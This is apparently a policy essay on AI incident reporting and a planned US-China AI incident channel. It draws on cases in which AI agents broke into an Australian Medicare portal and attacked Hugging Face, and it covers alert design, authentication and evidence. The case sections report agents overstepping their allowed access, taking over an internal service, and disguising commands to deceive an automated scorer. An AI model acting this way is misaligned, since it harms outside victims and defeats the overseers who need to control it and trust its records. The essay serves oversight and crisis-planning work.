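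California's incident report form leaves out information that a diplomatic warning would need. According to the text on CounselStack, it asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not specifically ask which country's systems the model entered or whether the model is still active, both of which a foreign government would want to know immediately.

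When OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before the Australian parliament in October 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement for companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discovered it, though members of Congress had introduced a bill, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. The US government had by then agreed to warn China about serious incidents, but it still depended largely on what companies chose to tell it.

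### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI gave a research task about public spending on medicines to an experimental model it never intended to release. The model got into non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI dates the access to 18 June, when it was already early on 19 June in Canberra.

The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct who knew what and when.

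| Step | Date (Australian time) | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 29 days |
| Agency staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| The Australian Signals Directorate, a digital intelligence agency, hears of it | 15 September, 5.26 p.m. | 4 days |
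| The offices of the prime minister and other ministers hear of it | 19 September | 4 days |

News of the breach took 92 days to get from the portal to the prime minister's office. OpenAI had not recorded the breach for up to 54 of those days, and then held the information for another 29. The Australian government had the information for the last nine days before it reached the prime minister's office.

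OpenAI reported the matter as a "security vulnerability" to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Over the following days, Services Australia's staff checked that the weakness was real, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. They did not contact the country's AI Safety Institute until a ministerial aide asked about it on 19 September. This was reasonable from the agency's point of view, because staff were judging the damage and a small flaw in a statistics website is an ordinary problem, but ministers cared about who had caused the damage.

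OpenAI had missed a better opportunity to pass on the news in early September, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told parliament that Altman did not know about it at the time, although others in the company did.

The first report also seems to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). A government that passes on a company's first account may therefore have to correct it, so a reporting rule should require updates.

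### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of their hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Event | Date | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor raises an alert; staff trace it to the test and let the test continue | 27 June | 14 before |
| After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service | 5 July | 6 before |
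| Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 0–2 after |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 16 July | 5 after |
| New alerts lead OpenAI to investigate its own agents | 19 July | 8 after |
| OpenAI connects them to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 20 July | 9 after |
| OpenAI informs the public | 21 July | 10 after |

OpenAI's staff had two chances to act before any outsider was harmed. After the second, they took the service offline and tightened some controls, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the messages its agents had been leaving each other.

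On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the attack might have affected its data. Three days later the two companies, which each had part of the evidence, compared findings. Hugging Face reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server, which pointed directly to OpenAI as the source of the attack.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, put the delay at roughly ten days, close to the nine days implied by OpenAI's own dates. Outsiders have less evidence about the missed alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. That period begins after both early alerts and ends a week before OpenAI made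 the connection.

### What a hotline could have carried

Suppose both victims had been in China, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing had been open. In the Hugging Face case, Washington might have learned on 5 July, under a very strict reporting law, that a company had lost control of an internal service, but there would have been no Chinese victim to warn yet.

On 16 July, Beijing could have sent Washington a question and a list of the addresses and server names that investigators had found. If Washington had forwarded the list to American AI developers, OpenAI could have recognised its server the same day, four days earlier than it did. Any assurance from Washington before 20 July would have been a guess, but on that day it could have replied that a private company's agents were responsible, that nobody had intended the attack and that the company was shutting down the test.

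The most useful early message would thus have been a question from the victim. To answer it, the government receiving it would need an emergency contact at every large developer and the power to demand a quick reply. None of the laws in the table was designed for this. They require companies to report what they find, but a company may not know to look for anything until information arrives from a foreign victim.

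The Medicare case would have gone differently, because the victim had noticed nothing and had no reason to ask. Washington could not have sent a warning before 12 August, when OpenAI had the incident on record. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have required a report by 15 August. California's 15-day deadline would have required one by 27 August, still two weeks before OpenAI's email. Neither deadline would have shortened the first 54 days.

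The agent had finished its task long before August, so there was no longer an emergency. A late message would still have been worth sending, because if Chinese investigators had found the traces themselves months later, they would have wondered why the Americans had kept quiet.

### Why companies report late or not at all

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Late disclosure is therefore a problem on both sides of the planned US-China channel.

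Much of the delay comes from weak monitoring. OpenAI found the Australian breaches only because it reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, far more than a small developer could afford. A company that searches less will find and report less, so a long list of disclosed incidents may partly reflect a careful search. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases.

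Some companies also wait because they want to be sure. Kwon told parliament that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI was defending itself, but these explanations are plausible. Engineers who find a flaw in someone else's website normally write to its security team, not to a minister.

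Other companies may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose an honest report costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering the incident if the company hides it. The company would then expect to save money by staying silent, unless being caught added a penalty of more than $190 million to those costs. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

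The chance that an unreported incident will be discovered may often be low. Kwon accepted that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written to the agency. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI's review costs in two days. A fine of that size would do little to deter a large company that worried only about money, though the embarrassment of being caught might be a stronger deterrent.

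### Making companies report

The Australian government has gone furthest in response to these cases. In November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised mandatory reporting and a regulator able to impose significant penalties (Renju Jose, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Reuters). The review's recommendation is weaker than his promise, asking the government to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). The review creates no duty and sets no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026). The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

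OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome such a law, and they have reasons to want one. Kwon said that OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard for itself and would rather have society's representatives set one. A common rule would also expose competitors that currently say nothing. Legislators would still have to decide how short the deadline should be and which incidents the law should cover.

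Australia is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. This would give developers a reason to invest in better controls, but it would also make honest reporting riskier. Companies that report in time are therefore expected to receive some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In the example above, suppose this protection cut the cost of reporting from $10 million to $2 million, while a company caught hiding an incident still bore the full $10 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the extra penalty needed to deter concealment would fall from $190 million to $30 million. The protection should depend on how quickly a company reports, or companies could claim it for reports they made only because a journalist was about to publish.

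Governments can also make incidents harder to conceal. SB 53 protects employees who work on AI risks if they report concerns to regulators, and requires large developers to maintain anonymous internal reporting channels, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. An Australian parliamentary committee has proposed giving outside auditors access to companies' systems and requiring them to report incidents to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Auditors could help most with incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed or wants to pursue, if they can read the logs of internal tests. They would need to visit more than once a year to report incidents quickly enough for a hotline.

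Confidentiality may also encourage companies to be frank. The public cannot obtain SB 53 reports through records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be removed from the reports before even legislators see them, according to CalMatters (2025). But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies report what they should. An anonymised annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027, will give them some information.

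Better monitoring would save the most time, since 54 of the 92 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI had a record of the breach. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they should not. With this system, the company told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. A law could require such monitoring directly, so that companies would not benefit from failing to look for breaches.

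Companies should also send reports before they finish investigating. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon told parliament OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". A first message might give only the time, the system affected and whether the agent is still running, and a later one the cause, as in the convention on nuclear accidents.

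Governments need to name one office that answers at all hours and knows whom to call next. Such an office could have spared Australia most of the nine days between the email and the prime minister being told. In the United States, OpenAI was still working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the federal government in mid-September, nine days before the country announced its incident channel with China.

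## Sending an alert and judging whether to believe it

Once officials decide that an incident passes the threshold, they have to alert a government that may suspect them of lying. In the hospital example, an AI agent from a company in country A enters a hospital's network in country B at 2 a.m. The company notices at 5 but cannot stop the agent until 7. Country A's officials are ready to send an alert shortly after 6.

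### Who sends the alert

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, suggests pairing diplomats with technical staff to handle alerts between Washington and Beijing. The State Department could run the American side with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests advanced models. In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, which could send an alert to technical experts without first referring it to higher political officials.

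Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political disputes disrupt military contacts more easily. But when a military drone malfunctions, a civilian office depends on the armed forces for information, so it would need its own link to the defence ministry.

The duty officer in country A should immediately pass on what the company has reported. Country B will also want an assurance that no government agency ordered the intrusion, but the duty officer probably doesn't know what country A's spies are doing. A senior official has to ask them first, so the assurance should follow in a second message from someone with the authority to give it. If an assurance turned out to be false, country B would have less reason to believe the next one.

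Elmgren and Koh would restrict the channel to technical facts and exclude attribution, the question of who was responsible. They would also use other means for clearly hostile acts by states. These limits would protect the channel from political arguments. But when the alert arrives, country B most wants to find out whether the intrusion was hostile, and it doesn't yet know.

### What the alert contains

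The first alert should be short and should mark unknown facts as unknown, because a reader could take a blank to mean "no". A later update can correct the alert.

| Item | First alert, 6.10 a.m. | Update, 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| System involved | An AI agent that a private company was testing | The company's name and the model version |
| Time | Entered the network at about 2 a.m. | Entered at 2.04 a.m.; last action at 7 a.m. |
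| Targets | One hospital; others possible | One hospital; the company's logs show no others |
| Containment | Still running; the company is trying to stop it | Stopped at 7 a.m. |
| Cause | Unknown | Probably a faulty setting in the test environment |
| Help requested | Disconnect the affected systems and keep their logs | Confirm that the activity has stopped |

Times in the alert need a time zone, because one event can fall on different dates in two countries, as the Medicare breach did. The alert should also give a contact for technical questions, since the hospital's engineers will have some within minutes.

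Elmgren and Koh recommend basing a shared template on existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Using them would help both sides use the same terms. But they are mainly meant for recording and classifying incidents, so governments would have to add the details that defenders need, such as the addresses the agent is using.

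Even a short message can be mistranslated. In English, an "agent" can be a program or a spy, so a translator could mistake a notice about an escaped AI agent for an admission of espionage. Governments can agree on translations of the main terms in advance and give each standard message a code, so that only names, times and places need translating during an emergency.

### Proving who sent it

Country B must also check that the message came from country A's government. A familiar voice is poor proof. A Russian prankster once convinced Andrzej Duda, the former Polish president, that he was talking to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026). The institute, an American think tank, has compiled a database of such hoax calls, which AI-generated voices and video make easier to stage.

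Encryption offers better proof of who sent a message. If officials exchange secret keys in person beforehand, a message that opens with the right key must have come from someone who holds that key. The sender's staff must also identify themselves to the device, for example with a password and a physical security key, in case an intruder gets into the building or the network. These checks don't show that the message is true, since a government can lie over a secure line.

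The receiving device can confirm automatically that it has decrypted the message. A person should then acknowledge the message within an agreed time, perhaps 15 minutes, which would not mean accepting the sender's account. Without such a deadline, officials in the sending country could mistake an ordinary delay for a sign that the receiving country was preparing to retaliate.

A fuller reply would report what the hospital has seen and ask for anything its engineers lack. The two sides would keep exchanging updates until they agreed the incident was over. In the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose, standing groups that include technical officials and industry representatives would later review the incident and could ask the company directly why its controls had failed.

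### Backup links and rehearsals

An escaped agent might get into the networks that carry the alert, where it could delay or read messages. A backup link should therefore use separate equipment and a separate route.

CATALINK is the most developed design for such a link, though its purpose is to prevent or stop a nuclear war. It grew out of workshops at Stanford University in 2019. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, describes how it would work. Each leader of a nuclear-armed state would have a "Puck", a small computer that does little except encrypt and decrypt short texts. The designers would publish the design of every part, including the processor, and each state could build its own Puck in factories it trusts. Each sender could also choose its own encryption method, so nobody would have to rely on an American standard.

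The messages would travel over a network of relays called ROCCS, which could use radio, satellites, cables or ships, depending on what still worked. The relays would send encrypted traffic all the time, so outsiders wouldn't notice when leaders were talking and engineers would find faults before a crisis. A later addition, the "Broker", would choose the route for each message.

The 2020 cost estimates for developing the device and the network total about $30 million, a small sum for a government. Political support has been harder to find. In April 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology was still seeking the backing of nuclear-armed states (*The CATALINK Brief*, 2026), although Switzerland and Germany had agreed to support the project through 2027.

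An AI incident line could do without most of CATALINK's protection against nuclear explosions, but its published design, keys exchanged in person and separate network would all be useful. A low-capacity link can't carry large log files, but it can carry a file's digital fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. Country A could send the logs over the internet and their fingerprints over the low-capacity link, so that country B could check that nobody had altered the files on the way.

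CATALINK's designers also want a daily test signal, rehearsals that include senior decision-makers, and distress codes that let an operator warn that the system itself may be compromised. Rehearsals can reveal that a night officer lacks the hospital regulator's number or that two agencies each expect the other to reply.

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology simulated a communications failure with diplomats, policy experts and technologists in Geneva. The participants played four fictional nuclear-armed countries whose internet and secure military links failed after damage to undersea cables. As more systems broke down, the players could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical failure, and events moved faster than they could check their information. Some tried social media and public speeches, which created new doubts. Intermediaries could help confirm a message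 but might take too long.

These preliminary findings come from one exercise, run by the organisation that promotes CATALINK, and no group of players had a working backup for comparison. The exercise shows that the confusion is plausible, but not how much of it a better line would remove.

### How much a message should change the receiver's mind

Suppose officials in country B initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. They expect country A to send the message "this was an accident" in 90% of accidents, but also in 40% of attacks, in order to delay B's response. These figures are illustrative.

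Out of 200 such intrusions, 100 would be accidents and 100 attacks. Country B would receive 90 honest messages and 40 false ones, so 40 of the 130 messages would come from attackers. A message would therefore lower Country B's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 31%, which may not be enough to stop a commander from preparing to retaliate.

If country A adds evidence that an attacker could supply only 5% of the time, country B would receive 90 honest messages with evidence and five false ones. The probability it assigns to an attack would then fall to about 5%, though this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

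| What country B receives | Sent in accidents | Sent in attacks | Belief in an attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A message without evidence | 90% | 40% | 31% |
| The same message, if every attacker sends it | 90% | 100% | 53% |
| A message with evidence that is hard to fake | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| The same evidence, if honest senders can supply it only half as often | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| A message in the first hour, if governments rarely learn of accidents that soon | 20% | 40% | 67% |

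If denials work, attackers have a reason to send them every time, which makes them worthless. Rules that make evidence a normal part of an alert would help, because country B would notice if evidence was missing.

A quick denial can also make country B more suspicious, because an attacker can have its denial ready, while a government with an honest explanation may still be waiting for a company to report. Faster domestic reporting would make an early message more believable as well as more useful.

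The effect of an alert also depends on how likely country B thought an attack was before receiving it. If the two countries were already close to war and country B thought an attack 90% likely, the message alone would lower that only to 80%. With the evidence, it would fall to about 33%. A hotline that can settle doubts in calm periods may therefore fail during a confrontation over Taiwan.

With the original figures, country B would hear nothing in ten accidents and 60 attacks, so silence would also raise its belief in an attack, to about 86%. This assumes that country A knows about the intrusion and has a working line. If either is in doubt, silence is much weaker evidence of an attack, which is a good reason to test the line often.

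Honest reports about small accidents can build some trust, especially if the receiver can check them. But a government planning an attack could report small accidents honestly for years so that the receiver would believe a later lie.

### Evidence that is hard to fake

Country B would learn more from the company's test instructions and internal alerts than from its logs. The instructions and alerts could show that staff had given the agent a different task and were surprised by what it did. If the logs list the same actions at the same times as the hospital's own records, they probably describe the real intrusion, but an intelligence service that had carried out the attack would have matching logs too.

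Even an honest company's logs can be wrong. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* relays findings from METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face attack. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents made it look as if they were running one command while running another. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but the deception could also mislead an investigator. Records the agent could not edit, such as those from a cloud provider or the hospital, would be more reliable.

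A company could deposit a fingerprint of its logs with an outside body every hour and keep the contents private until an incident occurred. If it then showed country B a log that matched the fingerprint, country B would know that nobody had changed the log since the deposit. The fingerprints would not expose a government that had planned its deception and created a false log from the beginning.

Country A could also let country B watch the agent being stopped. It might announce at 6.50 a.m. that the company would cut off the agent's computers at 7, and the hospital's engineers would then see the traffic end on time. This would show that country A had found the right system and was willing to shut it down. An attacker could do the same after stealing what it wanted, so the test is most convincing when an attacker would still gain from continuing the intrusion.

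The most useful evidence may be a full list of the agent's server addresses, the passwords it stole and the files it changed. The hospital could use it to remove the intruder completely, which a real attacker would not want. An attacker might hand over nine entry points and keep a tenth, but that would be very risky, because country B would have strong evidence of deception if it found the tenth.

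Sharing this evidence can expose country A's secrets. The logs of an agent that is good at hacking may contain working attack methods, which a rival could use on other hospitals, and may reveal how capable an unreleased model is. Country B also reveals secrets when it confirms which entries match its own records, because country A learns what country B's defenders can see and what they miss.

Governments can reduce these risks by first sharing addresses, times and account names, which help the victim without revealing how the agent broke in. Country A can report the software flaw to the product's maker, so that customers get a fix before anyone gets the full logs. Some secrets will still be too valuable to share, and country A would then have to accept that country B may not believe the alert.

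### Minutes for agents, hours for officials

An AI agent can keep trying new targets while officials are still looking for the right person to call. The existing US-China defence line requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. In Ruhl's example of a civilian model misbehaving in a third country, Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together.

Suppose a company needs 20 minutes to confirm that an AI agent has escaped. Officials then spend 40 minutes finding the right person and another 60 getting a minister's approval. Translating and sending the alert takes ten minutes, and the foreign duty officer needs 20 more to reach the victim. If the agent breaks into a new system every five minutes, it will have entered 30 systems in those two and a half hours. A permanently staffed desk and advance approval for standard alerts would cut the process to 50 minutes,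 by which time the agent would have entered ten.

Better equipment would save less time than this. Even on CATALINK, it would take about ten minutes at best to start the device and write, send and read a message, though messages translated in advance would shorten this considerably. A question and its answer could therefore take 20 minutes.

Governments could respond faster by connecting their technical response teams directly. When a company confirmed that an AI agent had escaped, its government's computer emergency team could automatically send the agent's addresses and account names to the team in the affected country. Software there could search for them, block them temporarily and alert a person. That team could send back its own list, which the first government could check against its AI developers' records.

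Automatic contact could limit the damage before any diplomat had read a message. People would still have to establish whether anyone had ordered the intrusion and decide whether to commit their government to holding back its forces, but they would have more time if the agent had already stopped spreading.

The connection would also create risks. A hostile government could put the address of a payment network or a hospital supplier on its list and trick the other side into blocking it. A false alarm could set off blocks in both countries, and each might mistake them for an attack by the other. Automatic responses should therefore be temporary and easy to reverse. Software should not be able to block services on an agreed list of essential ones without human approval, and no alert should automatically trigger a counterattack.

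### What the receiver must be able to do

An alert helps Country B only if the country can act on it. The duty officer has to know whom to call at the hospital, and someone needs the authority to disconnect the hospital's systems. Engineers then have to find the agent's changes and restore the records, while the armed forces hold off on responding.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (August 2026) argue that laws on incident reporting assume the recipient can work out where an incident came from, contain it and repair the damage. To find gaps in these abilities, they propose that planners collect a wide range of possible crises and ask what a government would have to do in each one, without first trying to predict which is most likely.

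The researchers assembled nearly 30 scenarios involving loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether the government would need a given capability, whether it could improvise that capability in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated how much the capability would help and what harm it might do.

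Researchers rated 13 capabilities and found that, in some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were indispensable. They conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That conclusion is too strong for the hospital case, where disconnecting one network would protect patients even if nobody could trace the agent. It is more convincing for a model that has copied itself to rented computers in several countries, because a single copy that officials missed could spread again.

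Mengesha and colleagues call their figures illustrative. They did the ratings themselves, covered only a fifth of the capabilities, and gave each of those at most two ratings. Still, their results suggest starting with coordination, such as mobilising the right institutions, which helped in the widest range of scenarios and took few resources to prepare. They recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking in advance which contacts at AI companies and allied governments would take part.

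But coordination rarely decided the outcome by itself. When the researchers counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32%. A government therefore needs the legal power and technical means to shut a system down, as well as a good contact list. It may also need help from abroad, since it cannot easily switch off computers in another country.

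Both ends of a US-China hotline have weaknesses. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the main US federal body for testing AI has an annual budget of $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. China has broad powers over its technology companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. An American warning could reach Beijing within minutes but then be delayed while officials decided who should handle it.

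## The AI incident channel agreed by the United States and China

In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel between their governments for AI incidents. By early December neither government had published rules for it or announced that it was open. The agreement followed more than two years of occasional diplomacy, during which China kept objecting to American limits on its access to technology.

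### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese diplomats and national security officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They did not meet again on the subject before President Joe Biden left office.

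In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed at a meeting in Lima that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the pledge in its written summary of the meeting. But the two leaders set up no channel for asking questions about AI and no way to check whether either side was keeping the pledge.

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had made discussion of the subject more pragmatic, and they considered the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a July Reuters report that the first AI talks of Trump's presidency would take place in September.

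Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. Asia Times (2026) reported that they cited the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. This explanation flatters Beijing, but it may have made the talks easier to accept, since Chinese officials could present them at home as a request from a worried rival.

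US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. He focused on creating the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's commerce ministry later confirmed that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to National Business Daily's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent called the talks on trade and AI "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026).

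Bessent and He have direct access to their presidents, and their teams were already in their eighth round of trade consultations, so they already had a working relationship. But neither man runs an intelligence service, an army or an institute that tests AI models. Choosing them also ties the incident channel to the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could stop work on the channel, just as a quarrel over Taiwan stopped military talks in 2022.

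### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account late on 25 September, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published a Chinese one on 26 September. The table compares the American wording quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) with the English wording of Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
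|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| The next round | "by November 2026" | "in November" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

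The most obvious difference is the name of the technology. According to the White House, both countries agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake".

This could cause trouble in an emergency. Many AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human. If Washington sent an alert about an "SI incident" and a translator took the words literally, officials in Beijing might think the United States had built such a system and lost control of it. An agreed translation of both terms would prevent this misunderstanding.

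The phrase "AI-related incidents" may also be broader than "AI incidents". It could include an ordinary computer failure that an AI system made worse, or a fraud that criminals committed using a chatbot. The difference may be only stylistic, since neither government has defined its term.

More importantly, both texts commit the governments to establishing a channel, but neither obliges them to use it. A government could install the equipment, never report an accident and still meet its September commitment. By contrast, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to notify the other of certain events.

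### Bessent's speech in New York

Bessent gave a fuller description on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the 60th anniversary of the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), he said the direct channel would let either country promptly warn the other of a serious AI incident. He presented the wider dialogue as a way to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings between them.

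Bessent's version was more demanding than the September texts, which mention neither prompt warnings nor serious incidents. He also wanted the two countries to exchange their practices for testing advanced models, which those texts don't mention either. iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) described both the channel and the exchange as things Washington hoped to achieve with China, so the exchange is best understood as an American proposal.

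China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner. He called for more cooperation in trade, technology and other fields, and for careful management of differences. In iFeng's account, he made no specific offer on AI incidents or testing.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on the military use of AI.

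The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of the agreement from Bessent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an air campaign and software then chose 500 targets, the campaign would satisfy the second description because a human launched it. Under the first, a human would also have to take part in choosing each target.

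Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the US government has not explained how much human involvement is enough. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems.

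VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding is therefore formally weaker than the 2024 nuclear pledge, although it would cover far more decisions.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries can. He fears that commanders under wartime pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. Even when a person must approve a recommendation, ten seconds may be too little time to question it. Liao also said that researchers still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war, and urged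 them to develop these before a disaster.

An incident channel and a promise to keep humans involved could support each other. If a drone fired on a ship without permission, the drone's government could use the channel to explain that it had not ordered the attack. But neither the United States nor China has said whether the channel will cover military systems.

### The dialogue planned for 27 November

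The Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, and that their teams had already held several rounds of discussions about the agenda and participants. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the month of the next round.

There is no public confirmation of whether the dialogue took place, was postponed or was cancelled, and no result has been published. The South China Morning Post noted in December that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the APEC summit. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that the newspaper described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear.

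This silence is some evidence that the two leaders of the talks did not formally meet. China's commerce ministry announced September's AI dialogue within days. A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced the results on the 25th, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). If He and Bessent had met on the 27th, the ministry would probably have said so. Technical staff could still have met privately, and officials may have had good reasons not to publicise a discussion of recent accidents.

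Trump and Xi will have another opportunity to name the offices responsible for the channel, or to set a new date for the dialogue, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Each leader intended to attend the other's summit, according to the White House text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

### What the governments have left open

Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Bessent has since said little in his speeches to clarify either point.

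| Question | Public answer by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which incidents justify an alert? | Bessent spoke of serious incidents but did not define them |
| Must a government send an alert? | The September texts contain no such duty |
| Who runs the channel? | Bessent and He lead the talks, but neither government has named an operator |
| How soon must the other side reply? | None |
| What must AI companies report? | None specific to the channel |
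| Does it cover military systems? | None |
| Is it open? | In November, Bessent described it as still under construction |

Officials may have settled some of these points in private, and they have good reason to keep the channel's encryption and technical addresses secret. But they can't keep the triggers entirely secret, because companies need to know which events to report. If the name of the responsible office were also public, a company that discovered an escaped agent at night would know whom to contact.

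Each government could choose a duty office in a few days, and the two offices could begin with encrypted email. Legally requiring American companies to report incidents would take longer, since Congress would probably have to pass a law. The governments could open the line before then, because companies can already report voluntarily.

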